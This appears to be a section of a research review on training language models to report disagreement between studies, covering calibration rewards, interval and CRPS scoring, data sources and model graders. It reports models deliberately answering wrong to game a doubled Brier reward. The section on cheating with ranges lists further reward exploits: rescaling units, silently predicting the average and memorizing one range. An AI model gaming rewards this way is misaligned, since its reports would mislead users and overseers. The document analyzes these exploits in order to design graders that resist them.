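This discourages bluffing, but it wouldn't teach a model to report heterogeneity. Suppose a grader asks whether the treatments in literatures B and C work on average. The correct answer is almost certainly "yes" for both, and "yes" earns the full point with or without a warning that C's benefit varies. A penalty for mistakes doesn't help, because the model has good reason to be confident in both answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories.

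### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, after each answer, and subtracted a Brier score from the usual point:

$$\text{reward} = o - (q - o)^2$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

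The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals p, and the first term grows with p. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

Damani and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some passages so that the model often had to answer with incomplete information. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

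| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on questions like those in training. On other tests, the model's confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and it was sometimes highly confident in contradictory answers. Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the prompt did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

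### Wrong on purpose

The model's incentives depend on how the two parts of the reward are weighted. If the Brier term counts double, an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero, so the model does better by failing any question it would probably get wrong.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn this trick. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, with several rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions similar to those Damani and colleagues used.

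| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| With the Brier term | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| With the Brier term doubled | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled term, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero. Tan and colleagues prove which rewards avoid the problem, but only for questions with a single answer that is completely right or completely wrong, whereas a report on conflicting trials can be partly right.

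### Training text that a reader can use

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, an earlier paper on longer answers, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judged a paragraph by what a reader could predict after reading it. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from Llama 2 7B and had a stronger model merge them into a summary that expressed confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. They trained Llama to imitate these summaries, then had it write new paragraphs for a simulated reader, which assigned probabilities to possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the correct answer.

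The trained model wrote sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer". Readers of its paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from models trained only to be factual, with similar or better accuracy. This held for both human and simulated readers. Simulated readers also did better on biomedical questions, a subject outside the training data.

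Grading the reader's forecast suits reports of disagreement because it doesn't prescribe wording. The model would be rewarded for writing "The benefit ranged from none to large" if that helped the reader predict what happens in a new clinic. But the first stage wouldn't work here, because it derives confidence from the model's repeated answers, which don't measure the spread between studies.

Several projects in 2026 built on the reward with the Brier term. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model when its confidence matches its success rate over repeated attempts at the same question.

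Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a set of medical cases, this raised the average number of correct diagnoses in three answers from 0.65, for a single-answer model asked three times, to 0.77, but lowered the accuracy of the first diagnosis from 55% to 43%. Such a list comes closer to describing a spread, but its percentages are still estimates of how likely each diagnosis is to be correct, whereas in literature C an effect of zero and an effect of 0.60 can both be correct, in different places.

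### Training on real experiments

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained system whose task is closest to a meta-analyst's. The team made 96,000 training exercises from published data on drugs, gene editing and human genetics. Each exercise hides the result of one experiment, such as whether a drug raises the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line. The model is given up to 16 other results, some closely related and some irrelevant, and forecasts whether the hidden one supports the hypothesis.

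Without this training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored no better than a constant forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. They gave stronger hypotheses higher probabilities than weaker ones, but their probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the best scored 0.177.

They also checked whether each new result changed the forecast by the right amount. The untrained model's changes were about eight times too large. One trained version's changes were close to the right size, but the version with the best Brier score still made changes more than twice as large as they should have been. A model can therefore forecast well on average and still give a single study the wrong weight, which matters if it has to explain why it gives one trial more weight than another.

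When they trained a version on two of the fields and tested it on the third, it remained calibrated but no longer ranked hypotheses well. Even the calibration may be partly due to the design, since exactly half the hypotheses in every field were true. Each forecast is also a single probability. For C, such a model could learn to give an 85% chance of benefit in a new setting, but that number could describe either a treatment that helps a little everywhere or one that helps a lot in some places.

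### Scoring a range

The model has to state a range, and the score has to penalize ranges that are too wide or too narrow. Counting how often ranges contain the outcome isn't enough because, as *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes, a model that always answers "between minus infinity and infinity" would never miss.

Robert Winkler solved this problem in 1972 with the interval score. For a range from L to U that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

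$$\text{score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance by which the outcome falls outside}$$

and lower is better. For a 95% range, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance outside costs 40. *FinBench* (2026), which applies the score to financial forecasts, describes the two faults it penalizes as "cowardice" (a wide range) and "recklessness" (a narrow range that misses).

Suppose the true effects in C's field are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.24. A model that mistakes the confidence interval for a prediction interval would state a range of 0.04 to 0.56, which is 0.52 wide. In a clinic where the treatment does nothing, the effect is 0, which is 0.04 below the range. This adds a penalty of 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 to the width, for a score of 2.12. For B, suppose the true effect is 0.30 everywhere. The table gives the average score of three ranges.

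| Stated 95% range | C: effects vary | B: effect always 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 to 0.56 | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| −0.17 to 0.77 | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| −0.37 to 0.97 | 1.4 | 1.34 |

The narrow range scores worst of the three for C and best for B, so the same rule penalizes overconfidence in C and needless hedging in B. The middle range is the best possible for C because it leaves out exactly 2.5% of the true effects at each end. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) proves that the score always favours such a range and reports that models' own ranges for numerical estimates were too narrow.

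C's actual prediction interval is the widest range in the table. It scores worse than the middle range only because the calculation treats the mean and τ as known. A model that has only the six trials should still state a wider range than the middle one.

In about three-quarters of C's settings, the narrow range scores better than the widest one, but it scores worse on average because its occasional misses incur such large penalties. A model that saw only a few outcomes in training could therefore easily learn to report the narrow range.

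Some researchers score a whole forecast distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS} = \int (F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y])^2 \, dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, $y$ is the actual outcome, and $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS amounts to adding up a Brier score for every possible cut-off. It penalizes overconfidence less than the interval score does. If a model forecast a standard deviation of 0.10 for C instead of 0.24, its average CRPS would be 12% worse, while its interval score would more than double.

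Researchers have trained models with the CRPS, though not on scientific disagreement. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) applies it directly to the probabilities a model assigns to different numbers. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) samples several answers to the same question, scores them together as one distribution, and rewards each answer by how much the score would worsen without it. This training makes the answers vary by the right amount, but someone who asks only once would get a single number and not see the spread.

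### What the model should predict

A score needs an outcome to compare with the range. There are four plausible sources.

| Source | Advantage | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated literatures | The true effects and τ are known | The model learns the simulator's assumptions |
| Published meta-analyses | They cover many real questions | Their estimates inherit publication bias |
| Later studies withheld from the model | They are real outcomes | The model may have seen them in training |
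| Multi-laboratory replications | Publication bias can't affect them | There are few, mostly in psychology |

Only simulation can supply unlimited training examples. A program could draw an average effect and a τ, generate trials, leave out some of those with unremarkable results and write abstracts for the rest. But six small trials give only a rough estimate of τ, so the model's answers would depend heavily on how often the simulator made τ large. The simulator should therefore draw τ from the distribution found in large collections of real reviews. Even then, simulated abstracts would lack most of what makes real papers hard to compare.

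Published meta-analyses are easy to obtain, for example from the collection that Xie and colleagues built, but they have drawbacks as training targets. A review's prediction interval is calculated from its studies and is often unreliable when there are few. A model trained to reproduce the interval would learn the formula, including its faults, and a calculator can apply that formula without training. Most reviews also leave out τ, and a model may recall a well-known review instead of working from the evidence.

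Later studies can be used to test whether a range predicts what happens somewhere new, which is what a reader wants to know. But a study's result contains sampling error. Suppose the withheld study of B's treatment has 32 patients per group. Against its published result, the narrow range scores worse on average (about 2.1) than the widest (about 1.4). This reverses their ranking, so training would reward needless hedging. The grader can correct this by widening each range to allow for the new study's standard error before scoring it. The narrow range then scores better again, at about 1.2 compared with 1.7.

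The results of withheld studies can also leak to the model through the evidence it is shown or through its training data. Igoe and colleagues excluded each hidden experiment from the evidence used to predict it. They also asked for a forecast before showing any evidence, which shows how much a model already knows or can guess. The surest protection is to use only studies published after the model's training data ends, but then researchers must wait for results. Publication bias affects later studies too, so a model could score well by predicting the same exaggerated effects that journals prefer.

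Multi-laboratory replications avoid that bias and show directly how much an effect varies between laboratories. But the laboratories follow one protocol, so their results probably vary less than those of ordinary studies. The comparison described earlier covered only 15 effects, which is too few to train on, and many are famous enough that their outcomes could be in a model's training data. A sensible plan would be to train models on simulations, adjust them with recent withheld studies, and save new replications for the final test.

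### Other models as graders

A program can score a range, but it can't easily check whether a paragraph describes the disagreement fairly. Developers often use another language model for this, but Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They collected questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to unsolved scientific problems, and had each of five models answer the questions, judge between two opposing answers, and debate.

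The models often gave neutral answers, but when the same models compared two answers, they picked a winner much more often, even though the instructions allowed a tie. Debate didn't restore neutrality, and the judges' neutrality hardly depended on which models were debating. Training on such verdicts could make a balanced model take sides.

For example, the judges tended towards "no" on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. A 2023 Cochrane review found that cranberry products lower the risk for women with repeated infections and for children, but found no clear benefit for elderly people in institutions or for pregnant women. The best answer reports each group's result separately, which neither "no" nor a tie does.

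The models in this study, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old, and many of the questions were about taste or morals. Radharapu and colleagues also acknowledge that neutrality isn't always the right response to disagreement, and it would be wrong for literature B. But they also found that when judges scored answers one at a time, the scores depended more on the quality of the argument than on the position it defended. This weakness matters for science because a fluent account of the wrong τ might earn a high grade.

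Graders do better with a reference answer. Ha and colleagues had a model rate how well generated conclusions matched those of published meta-analyses, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with medical experts' ratings. For a report on disagreement, the reference could be the average, τ and moderators that a program calculated. The grader would then only have to check the text against them.

Band and colleagues' method offers a way to avoid asking for a verdict. A second model would read the report and state a range for the effect in a new clinic, and a program would give that range an interval score. A vague report would score badly because the second model couldn't turn "the evidence is mixed" into a useful range. The second model would have to ignore its prior knowledge of the topic, as the reader in Band and colleagues' method did. People would also need to read some of the reports,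 in case the two models developed phrases that people couldn't understand.

When a model must still give a grade, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) has it estimate a range for each grade and gives uncertain grades less influence on training. This limits the damage from erratic grades, but not from wrong grades with narrow ranges.

### How a model could cheat with ranges

A model has less opportunity to fail on purpose when it reports a range, because a worse range always gets a worse score. It could still cheat in other ways. The interval score has the same units as the effect, so a model that reported standard deviations instead of points on a symptom scale could divide its score by ten without improving its predictions. The average effect across all clinics is also easier to predict than the effect in one clinic, so a model could predict the average instead without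 saying so. The grader must therefore fix the outcome, the scale and the setting in advance.

A model could also memorize one range that suits most treatments. Stating −0.17 to 0.77 every time would score an average of 1.03 across B and C, only somewhat worse than the 0.82 for a model that gave each treatment its best range from the table. *OpenEstimate* (2025) compares models' forecasts with a statistical estimate from a small sample, and a similar comparison would expose this shortcut. The reward could depend on how much better a model scores than both a fixed range and the ordinary prediction interval. Training sets should also include many pairs like B and C, with the same average and confidence interval but a different τ.

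Finally, a model could put an accurate range at the end of a misleading paragraph. If users read only the first sentence, the reward should depend on what they can predict from that sentence alone.

### What nobody has tried

No one appears to have published a language model trained to report heterogeneity. Taherinezhad and colleagues leave the statistics to ordinary software, and Panagiotopoulou and colleagues trained an algorithm that groups similar studies but doesn't describe how their effects vary. Rewards for calibrated confidence, CRPS training, simulated readers and forecasts of withheld experiments have each worked in at least one setting, but combining them to train models to report on conflicting studies is still a proposal.

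Training may also be unnecessary for part of the job. A model with a calculator can already produce C's prediction interval, so any experiment should include an untrained model with a calculator and clear instructions. If the untrained model did as well as the trained one, developers could focus on extracting the numbers correctly.

Training is most likely to help when there are too few studies for the formula to work. For B, a model that had learned how much the effects of similar treatments usually vary could give a more realistic range than a range based on a τ of zero. Statisticians can do the same by giving τ a prior distribution based on earlier reviews, so the trained model would have to beat that method too.
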